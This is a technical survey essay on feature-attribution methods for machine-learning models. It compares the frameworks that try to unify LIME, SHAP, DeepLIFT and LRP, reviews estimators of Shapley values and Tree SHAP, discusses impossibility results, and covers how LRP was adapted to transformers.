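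The framework does well on the third test. Many combinations of the three choices had no existing method, and Covert and colleagues developed and compared more than 60 new methods that fill some of these gaps. They also proved results for whole groups of methods. For example, under certain conditions, every method that averages missing features over their distribution given the present ones measures how much information the features carry. A shorter version, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), describes the framework as "perhaps the broadest unifying theory yet". That is plausible if breadth means the number of methods, but the framework covers only one of the three methods that the 2017 paper tried to unify with Shapley values.

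### Fitting a simple model nearby

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extend LIME's idea of imitating a model near the input to eight methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They call it local function approximation. It chooses the simple model g that minimizes the average loss

E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

where ξ is random noise that perturbs x, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f at the perturbed input. The distribution of the noise defines the neighbourhood. With linear g, different neighbourhoods and losses give different methods.

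| Method | How it perturbs the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switches features off, with LIME's kernel | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | switches features off, with the Shapley kernel | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
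| Gradient times input | multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | gradients |

The other two methods are occlusion and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise.

Some of these methods fit the framework less neatly than they appear to in the table. Han and colleagues require g and f to take the same kind of input, and they criticize LIME for fitting a function of zeros and ones to a model with continuous inputs. But their derivation of LIME does the same. For occlusion, they list a neighbourhood in which only one feature is present at a time. Fitting the model's outputs there would give (2, 0) in the running example, not the occlusion scores of (1, −1). In their proof, they get the occlusion scores by fitting the drop in output when that feature is removed, so g no longer approximates f.

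Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT and LRP from their framework because the two methods lack implementation invariance. This is right for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule but too broad for LRP. In a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule equals gradient times input, which is one of the eight methods they include.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use the framework to argue that no explanation can be best in every neighbourhood. Let G be the class of simple models, and let

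d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs of the loss between f and g ]

The theorem states that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst loss is at least d(f, G), the largest error that even the best simple model in G must make when approximating f.

For any explanation g*, the proof defines a new neighbourhood as the straight line from x to the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss on that line is therefore the largest loss of g* anywhere, which can't be smaller than d(f, G), the lowest worst-case loss that any g in G achieves.

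The same reasoning applies to the four coalitions in the running example. The interaction is −1, so every additive explanation has an error of at least ¼ at one of them, and d is ¼ if we measure loss by absolute error. The occlusion scores with φ₀ = 1 fit three of the coalitions exactly, but they have an error of 1 in any neighbourhood that includes the empty coalition.

The theorem is correct, but it is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood can extend to an input that nobody would give the model, and a large loss there doesn't prove that another explanation would do better. The main claim can be justified more simply. If a neighbourhood contains a single point, any g that matches f at that point is a best explanation, so an explanation that was best in every neighbourhood would have to equal f everywhere.

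*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) addresses the more useful question of when an explanation at one input implies anything about other inputs. If the model could be any polynomial, its gradient at x implies nothing about how it classifies any finite set of other points, because whatever labels we choose for those points, some polynomial has both those labels and that gradient. Gradients become informative if we know they are bounded and can't change too fast. For example, suppose the slope at x is 1 and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. A step of length λ uphill then raises the output by at least λ − 0.25λ², so any step shorter than 4 must raise it.

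### Which perturbation counts?

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation exactly recovers the model when the model is simple. For the linear investment model 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, 1.05 and 10, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight times its input. They therefore recommend the plain gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data, and LIME and Kernel SHAP for binary data.

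This recommendation is partly sound, because switching a feature on and off can miss what happens in between. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so LIME would give x no credit even though the output is changing quickly at x = 1. But returning the weights is not always the goal, because showing where the existing capital came from requires multiplying each weight by its input.

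Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets, one about life expectancy by country and the other about home-equity loans. For each of 100 inputs, they ranked the features by importance, perturbed the least important ones and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

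The framework had implied this pattern, which means that the choice of perturbation can determine which attribution method ranks best in a comparison. However, the pattern is weak evidence for the no-free-lunch theorem, since it would also appear in a linear model, where the theorem does not apply. For example, setting the first investment to zero lowers the capital by $105,000, while setting the second to zero lowers it by $10,000. But adding $1,000 to the first investment raises the capital by $1,050, while adding $1,000 to the second raises it by $10,000. The rankings differ because the first test measures weight times value and the second measures weight alone.

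### How each method divides an interaction

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) cover more methods than Han and colleagues do, and say so in their title, *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They expand the model's output around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the features. They then group the terms by the features they contain. Terms with one feature make up its independent effect, and terms with several features make up the interaction effect of that group. Each method's score is a weighted sum of these effects:

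aᵢ = Σ over features j of wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ over groups S of wᵢ,S J(S)

where ψ(j) is the independent effect of feature j and J(S) is the interaction effect of group S. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) depends only on the coalition outputs. It is the same quantity as the part that Bordt and von Luxburg assign to a group, so the effects in the running example are 2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −1 for the pair.

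The function x₁²x₂ shows how the methods differ. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 9, and all of it comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₂.

| Method | What each feature gets from the interaction | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | an equal share | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | a share in proportion to its power | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Occlusion | all of it | 9 | 9 | 18 |
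| Gradient times input | all of it, multiplied by its power | 18 | 9 | 27 |

The last row contradicts Deng and colleagues' theorem on gradient times input. They say the method uses only the first-order term of the series, but for this function the first-order terms around zero are both 0. Their formula uses the gradient at x, whereas the series requires the gradient at the baseline. Their experiment couldn't have revealed this error, because the formula they checked for gradient times input is just the definition of the method.

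Deng and colleagues' account of LRP also has conflicting requirements for the activation function. They give LRP's basic rule the same formula as gradient times input, which requires ReLUs. But a ReLU network has no Taylor series that holds across its kinks, so they suggest softplus as a smooth substitute. With softplus, LRP no longer equals gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues saw LRP fail with softplus, among other functions.

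The results for DeepLIFT hold one layer at a time. Within a layer, Rescale divides interactions in proportion to the inputs' powers, as integrated gradients does. RevealCancel splits an interaction between positive and negative inputs in half, then divides one half among the positive inputs and the other among the negative inputs. The alpha-beta rule of LRP gives positive inputs some of the interactions that involve only negative inputs, which Deng and colleagues consider a mistake.

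These rules don't combine into fixed weights for a whole network. In the late-threshold network, Rescale splits the −1 interaction equally between the two features, giving scores of (1.5, −0.5). In the early-threshold network, it assigns the whole interaction to x₂, giving scores of (2, −1). The effects are identical in both networks, so the weights must depend on the layers.

LIME is not one of the fourteen methods, but some versions of it fit the framework well. With a constant-factor kernel and no penalty, LIME's scores are weighted Banzhaf values. Each feature then gets a fraction p^(|S| − 1) of every interaction it belongs to, where |S| is the number of features in the interaction and p is the probability that a feature is present. For x₁²x₂, each feature gets 9p. Occlusion is the case where p = 1.

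### Can the Taylor framework exclude anything?

The weighted sum has the same weakness as the additive form, because almost any scores fit it if the weights are unrestricted. In the running example, we can get 17 and 4 by giving each feature its independent effect and then assigning −15 times the interaction to x₁ and −4 times the interaction to x₂.

Deng and colleagues add three principles that do exclude methods. An attribution should cover almost all the terms of the series, it should not give an effect to features that weren't involved in it, and the shares of each effect should add up to the whole. By their assessment, Shapley values, integrated gradients, expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients over many baselines), Deep SHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT meet all three. Occlusion counts interactions more than once, the alpha-beta rule gives effects to uninvolved features,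 and the basic LRP rule leaves out most of the series. (The basic rule's actual fault is the same as that of gradient times input, which in the example above counts the interaction three times over.)

These principles don't determine a single method. Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy them but divide x₁²x₂ differently between x₁ and x₂. Deng and colleagues accept this and say that satisfying the principles doesn't make an attribution ideal.

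They also checked whether the principles predict performance. On small networks that classify digits, methods that met all three principles were usually better at predicting how the output changes when parts of the image are removed. On two larger image classifiers, such methods were only slightly better on average at locating the object. This is a modest success, since the principles are not defined in terms of either test. There is less evidence for the formulas for the methods that matter here. Deng and colleagues checked the formulas for seven methods and found errors below 3%, but none was a propagation method.

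### Two choices about what to include

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) combine feature removal and interactions in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. Functional ANOVA is a statistical technique that splits a function into a part for each group of features. Fumagalli and colleagues first distinguish three ways an explanation can handle a removed feature. It can use a fixed baseline, average over the data while ignoring correlations with the present features, or average over values that are likely given the present features.

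The next choice is how much of the interactions to give each feature. A pure effect leaves them out, a partial effect splits each interaction equally among its features, and a full effect gives each feature the whole of every interaction it belongs to. In the running example, the pure effects are (2, 0), the partial effects are the Shapley values (1.5, −0.5), and the full effects are the occlusion scores (1, −1). The scheme also applies to groups of features and to explanations of a whole dataset.

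Comparing the three effects can reveal interactions that are not visible in a single score. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and asked it for the sentiment. The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive. The word had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense for a word that signals a contrast.

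The framework also indicates when the choice of removal should matter. For example, averaging over all the data and averaging over likely values must give the same result when features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a model to four features, one of which had no effect on the target. The three kinds of removal agreed when the features were uncorrelated. When the correlation was 0.9, averaging over likely values gave the irrelevant feature as large a pure effect as the other features, because its value carried information about them.

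None of our three methods fits completely into the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues, who say that distance-based methods such as LIME are "not fully covered". A constant-factor kernel falls between their pure and full effects, with p = 0 at one end and p = 1 at the other, but LIME for tables removes features in a way that matches none of their three options. They connect gradient and propagation methods to the framework through the Taylor interactions of Deng and colleagues, so the problems with whole networks remain.

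### Why LIME and DeepLIFT keep ending up apart

The frameworks that specify how scores are computed cover either LIME or DeepLIFT, but not both. A framework that computes scores from the model's function alone can't include DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. If a framework relies on the model's slopes and layers instead, it can't include LIME, which uses neither. A framework can include both methods by not specifying where the scores come from, but then it excludes very little.

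These frameworks explain better than the additive form why particular methods agree or differ, but they don't achieve the unification that the 2017 paper promised. Covert and colleagues' framework is the most useful for comparing LIME with SHAP, and Ancona and colleagues' is the most useful for comparing DeepLIFT with LRP.

| Framework | LIME | DeepLIFT | LRP | Excludes plausible methods? | What it implies beyond its definition |
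|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive form (Lundberg and Lee) | yes | yes | yes | only methods that don't give one score per feature | little without extra properties; with them, the Shapley kernel |
| Modified gradients (Ancona and colleagues) | no | Rescale only | basic rule only | yes, such as occlusion | LRP fails with softplus; DeepLIFT resembles integrated gradients |
| Feature removal (Covert and colleagues) | yes, loosely for tables | no | no | yes, such as integrated gradients | more than 60 new methods |
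| Local approximation (Han and colleagues) | yes, loosely | no | basic rule in ReLU networks, though they exclude it | yes, such as DeepLIFT | the choice of perturbation affects which method wins a test |
| Taylor interactions (Deng and colleagues) | not included, but some kernels fit | one layer at a time | one layer at a time, with a faulty account of the basic rule | only with the three principles | methods that meet the principles tend to predict changes in output better |
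| Functional ANOVA and games (Fumagalli and colleagues) | partly | partly | partly | yes, such as LIME for tables | when different ways of removing features agree |

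## What did the unification deliver?

The 2017 paper led to better ways of estimating Shapley values, a fast exact algorithm for decision trees and a very popular software library. The additive form contributed directly only to the estimation methods. The tree algorithm came from choosing Shapley values, and much of the library's convenience comes from good programming.

### Estimating Shapley values by regression

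Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every coalition of features, so the standard shortcut is to draw random coalitions, add one feature to each and average the changes in output. This is inefficient because each pair of model runs helps estimate only one feature's score.

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions of features with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and fits an additive explanation to the model's outputs for them. It requires the explanation to match the model exactly at the empty and full coalitions. Each model evaluation helps to estimate every feature's score.

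The running example has outputs of 0, 2, 0 and 1, and only the two single-feature coalitions need sampling. If a fraction k of the draws contain only x₁, the regression gives scores of 1 + k and −k. These equal the Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5, when k is ½. If seven of ten draws happen to contain only x₁, the scores are 1.7 and −0.7.

Lundberg and Lee gave no guidance on how many draws to take, and it was unclear whether the estimates were right on average. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) constructed a provably unbiased version that replaces the sampled frequencies of features and pairs of features with their known probabilities. With the same seven draws out of ten, it gives 1.9 and −0.9, so its error is twice as large. Covert and Lee saw a similar pattern in 250 runs on one prediction from census data. Nearly all of the original method's error came from random variation,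 and its estimates varied much less than the unbiased version's.

Their most useful improvement was paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition along with its complement. In the running example, this fixes k at ½, so one pair gives the exact answer. The table shows how many samples each method needed for 100 predictions per dataset, relative to the fastest method.

| Method | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
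|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Unbiased version with pairs | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Unbiased version | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |

Pairing made Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average. It does not necessarily help for every model, and *Adalina* (2026) derives a condition under which it reduces the error of a related estimator. Covert and Lee also added error bars and a stopping rule, which ends the sampling once the largest standard deviation falls to, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

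### Choosing which coalitions to sample

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) point out that Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. A more principled choice from statistics is the leverage score, which measures how much one data point matters to a regression. Musco and Witter proved that a coalition's leverage score depends only on its size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a coalition size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP uses about 20% of its draws on coalitions with one feature present or one missing, compared with about 2% for Leverage SHAP.

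They also proved that a number of model runs roughly proportional to M log M is enough to fit the outputs almost as well as the true Shapley values do. The resulting error in the scores depends on γ, which measures how far the model is from additive. It is 0 for a model without interactions and 0.25 in the running example. In their experiments, the error grew with γ for every regression method.

Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets, using tree models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the shap library's version of Kernel SHAP. But the library already sampled coalitions in pairs and avoided repeats, and on most of the datasets those two refinements had made a bigger difference than the change from the library's version to Leverage SHAP. On the Communities dataset, with ten model runs per feature, the mean relative squared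 error was 0.118 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP.

Kernel SHAP itself had no comparable guarantee until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues proved one in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025). They showed that one can compute Shapley values either by solving a regression or by multiplying the outputs by a fixed matrix. The two calculations agree when they include every coalition, but not when they use only a sample of coalitions. Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP solve the regression, while the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP uses the multiplication.

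Chen, Seshadri and colleagues' bounds help to explain why regression usually does better than multiplication. The bound for multiplication depends on the size of the model's outputs, while the one for regression depends only on the part of the outputs that an additive explanation can't fit. They also found that no way of choosing coalitions was best in all their experiments, so Leverage SHAP's advantage doesn't always hold.

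### What the additive form adds

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) separates the additive fit from the Shapley values it helps to estimate. Because the Shapley values of a sum of two functions are the sums of their Shapley values, we can choose a simple approximation to the model, compute the approximation's Shapley values exactly, and use sampling only for the difference between the two.

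In the running example, h could be 2z₁, which has Shapley values of 2 and 0. The remainder is −1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley values are both −0.5. Adding the two sets of values gives the model's Shapley values, 1.5 and −0.5. The closer h is to the model, the smaller the remainder and the less noise sampling adds.

If h is the best additive fit and the correction uses the same coalitions as the fit, the correction is zero and the method is exactly Leverage SHAP. Witter and colleagues also tried decision trees for h. Their error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, although with few samples the trees did worse than Kernel SHAP. *PolySHAP* (2026) instead adds interaction terms to the regression and converts the result back to one score per feature.

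Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that in both sampling and regression methods, the main part of the error depends only on how the method draws coalitions and which h it uses, explicitly or implicitly.

| Method | Approximation h |
|---|---|
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | none (h = 0) |
| Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP | weighted additive fit |
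| PolySHAP | polynomial with interactions |
| Witter and colleagues' tree version | decision trees |

The result holds approximately once the number of samples is somewhat larger than the number of features, which is realistic. EASE, a new estimator based on this result, chooses both the coalitions and h to minimize the predicted error. It was more accurate than existing methods for the same number of model runs.

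This unification is more productive than the 2017 one because it predicts how accurate each method will be and suggests a better one. It also shows why the additive form is useful in estimation. An additive h is easy to fit and has obvious Shapley values, so it reduces the error with little computation when interactions are weak. When interactions are strong and there are enough samples, a richer h can do better.

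The shared form helped lead to this research, since Lundberg and Lee derived their regression by asking how LIME's regression could return Shapley values. But Charnes and colleagues had published the underlying identity in 1988, and including DeepLIFT and LRP in the class did not contribute.

### Exact scores for trees

Tree SHAP owes more to the consistency property. Lundberg and Lee motivated its first version in 2017 by placing the usual tree scores in the additive class and applying the uniqueness theorem. Lundberg, Erion and Lee then developed the case against those scores, which were additive but inconsistent, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018).

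The algorithm is exact and exponentially faster than going through all the coalitions. A simplified version with a single baseline shows how this is possible. A tree's output is the value of the leaf the input reaches, so we can score each leaf separately and add the results. Suppose a leaf has the value *v*, and the input reaches it only if certain features, *a* in number, are present and *b* others are missing. Each feature that must be present gets *v*(*a* − 1)!*b*!/(*a* + *b*)!, and each that must be missing gets −*v*·*a*!(*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)!.

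In the sickness example, the score is 5 for only one symptom, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the three relevant leaves contribute as follows.

| Leaf | Value | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever only | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| cough only | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 |

The method's computation grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of feature coalitions. A tree with 30 features and 100 leaves has over a billion coalitions, but the method needs only 100 small calculations.

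Tree SHAP also made research on estimation easier because it supplies the correct answers for tree models. Musco and Witter tested their methods on tree models for this reason, as did Chen, Seshadri and colleagues. Lundberg and colleagues extended Tree SHAP to interactions between features.

### One interface, many users

The SHAP library's documentation describes a primary interface called Explainer. The user supplies a model and a masker, which hides features and so plays the role of the mapping hₓ. Explainer then uses an algorithm suited to the model, such as one for trees, linear models or deep networks. This works well because the algorithms all compute the same quantity, Shapley values, either exactly or approximately.

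This design doesn't need the additive regression. Explainer's list of algorithms leaves out Kernel SHAP, which the library offers separately, but includes a permutation method. SHAP's *API Reference* describes this method as estimating Shapley values by going through orderings of the features.

The SHAP library also includes LIME, but the documentation's index lists it under "other" explainers. A common interface for LIME and SHAP doesn't require a common theory. Interpret-Community's *Supported Models* describes another library that wraps LIME's code to give it a uniform interface and automatically picks a SHAP algorithm to match the model.

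The shap library is widely used. In May 2025, ClickHouse's *shap* page listed 7.5 million downloads in the previous month and 301 million in total, though these counts include automatic installations, so the number of people is much smaller. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 81% of those firms used some explainability method, most often feature importance or Shapley values.

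SHAP's popularity is evidence that people find the software useful, not that the theory is right. Users still see the 2017 claim in its original form. The package description on Anaconda, a software distribution service, says that SHAP unites several previous methods and is "the only possible consistent and locally accurate additive feature attribution method based on expectations". It doesn't mention symmetry, which the theorem needs.

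### Which Shapley values?

The uniqueness theorem assumes a given way of handling missing features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that researchers handle them in many ways, with very different results, which makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

They also found that some versions give credit to features the model never uses. For example, suppose a model returns x₁, which is 0 or 1 equally often in the data, and x₂ always equals x₁. We want to explain the output at (1, 1).

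| How to fill in missing features | Output with none | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the data, ignoring present features | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Average over the data, given present features | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

In the last row, x₁ can be inferred from x₂, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model does not use it. Each row contains the correct Shapley values for its own coalition outputs, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the rows.

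The SHAP paper defines SHAP values as in the last row. But Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP by default fills in missing features without regard to the present ones, so it estimates the values so defined only if the features are independent. People who use the 2017 definition and people who use the software may therefore mean different scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing features from a single baseline and has a uniqueness result of its own. It gives a score of zero to any feature the model does not use. But the user still has to choose the baseline, and that choice can change the scores.

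The theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the credit once the coalition outputs are fixed, so "meaningless" is too strong. A defender could also argue that different questions call for different rows. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ is the average income in their neighbourhood. An auditor may want to know that the neighbourhood reveals the decision, which favours the last row. An applicant considering a move needs to know that moving wouldn't change the model's output, which favours a score of zero. The research on estimation mostly leaves this choice to the user. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues state that their methods work for any definition of the coalition outputs.

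### What the scores can't reveal

Another limit applies even when everyone agrees on how to fill in missing features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear, as Shapley values are. Completeness is essentially local accuracy, and linearity means that when models are added together, a feature's score in the combined model is the sum of its scores in the separate models.

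The one-feature models f(x) = x and f(x) = min(3x, 2 − x) both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But near x = 1, increasing x raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second.

The theorem generalizes this example. For any list of scores and any way the output might respond to one feature near x, some model has both those scores and that response. So the scores alone can't help us decide whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. A test that uses only the scores can do no better than random guessing in the worst case.

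The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to include the awkward ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes this assumption as complex functions with many piecewise linear parts. The theorem doesn't establish how often such models arise in training.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that any summary of a model loses information, so two different models can always share one. Their theorem goes further, showing that different models can share any list of scores. This is a reason not to use attribution scores for a question that has a more direct answer. For example, someone who wants to know what a small increase in x would do can run the model on a slightly larger x.

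*Sum-of-Parts* claims an even more negative result, that scores for single features fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead and proves a positive result for that approach.

The impossibility theorem is a problem for the argument that local accuracy makes one attribution method better than another, because local accuracy is one of the theorem's conditions. Gradients do not satisfy local accuracy, and they directly measure how the model's output responds to small changes in the input.

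### Did the methods merge?

Kernel SHAP adopted LIME's regression and changed the weights. LIME and SHAP merged in no other way, and LIME is still available as a separate method.

DeepLIFT came closer to merging with SHAP. Deep SHAP extended DeepLIFT with multiple baselines and extra rules for operations such as products and softmax. DeepLIFT later adopted some of these improvements, according to the shap library's PyPI page.

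LRP is the best test of what the unification delivered, because researchers had to redesign it for transformers after the SHAP paper appeared. They could have treated it as an approximation to Shapley values, but the problems they worked on came mostly from relevance propagation itself. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to measure the importance of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. It passed relevance back only as far as the heads, so it did not score the input words or need an additive explanation of them.

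Researchers who later extended LRP had to work out how relevance should pass through each new component. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP's rules inside the attention blocks but not in the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of a transformer. In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which has its own rules for attention.

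*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient way to compute scores like AttnLRP's. It multiplies each input by a modified gradient:

R(x) = x × (gradient of the output, with changed rules at some operations)

Gradient times input counts a product of two numbers twice, and halving the gradient at the product corrects the total. This correction is closely related to the modified gradients that Ancona and colleagues used to compare DeepLIFT with LRP, and it doesn't require coalitions or a Shapley kernel.

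The same paper measures how much a forecasting model depends on each input by averaging the absolute values of these scores over many examples. These averages are useful for ranking inputs, but they lose the additive form because they no longer add up to any prediction.

AttnLRP's successors still address problems specific to propagation. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) attributes relevance to the positions of words, which it calls the missing ingredient in explaining transformers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that a deep-learning library already records for computing gradients. It processes each operation only after all the relevance from later operations has arrived, with special handling for cases where the information an operation needs isn't available yet.

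Even the evaluations can bypass Shapley values, as when You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores.
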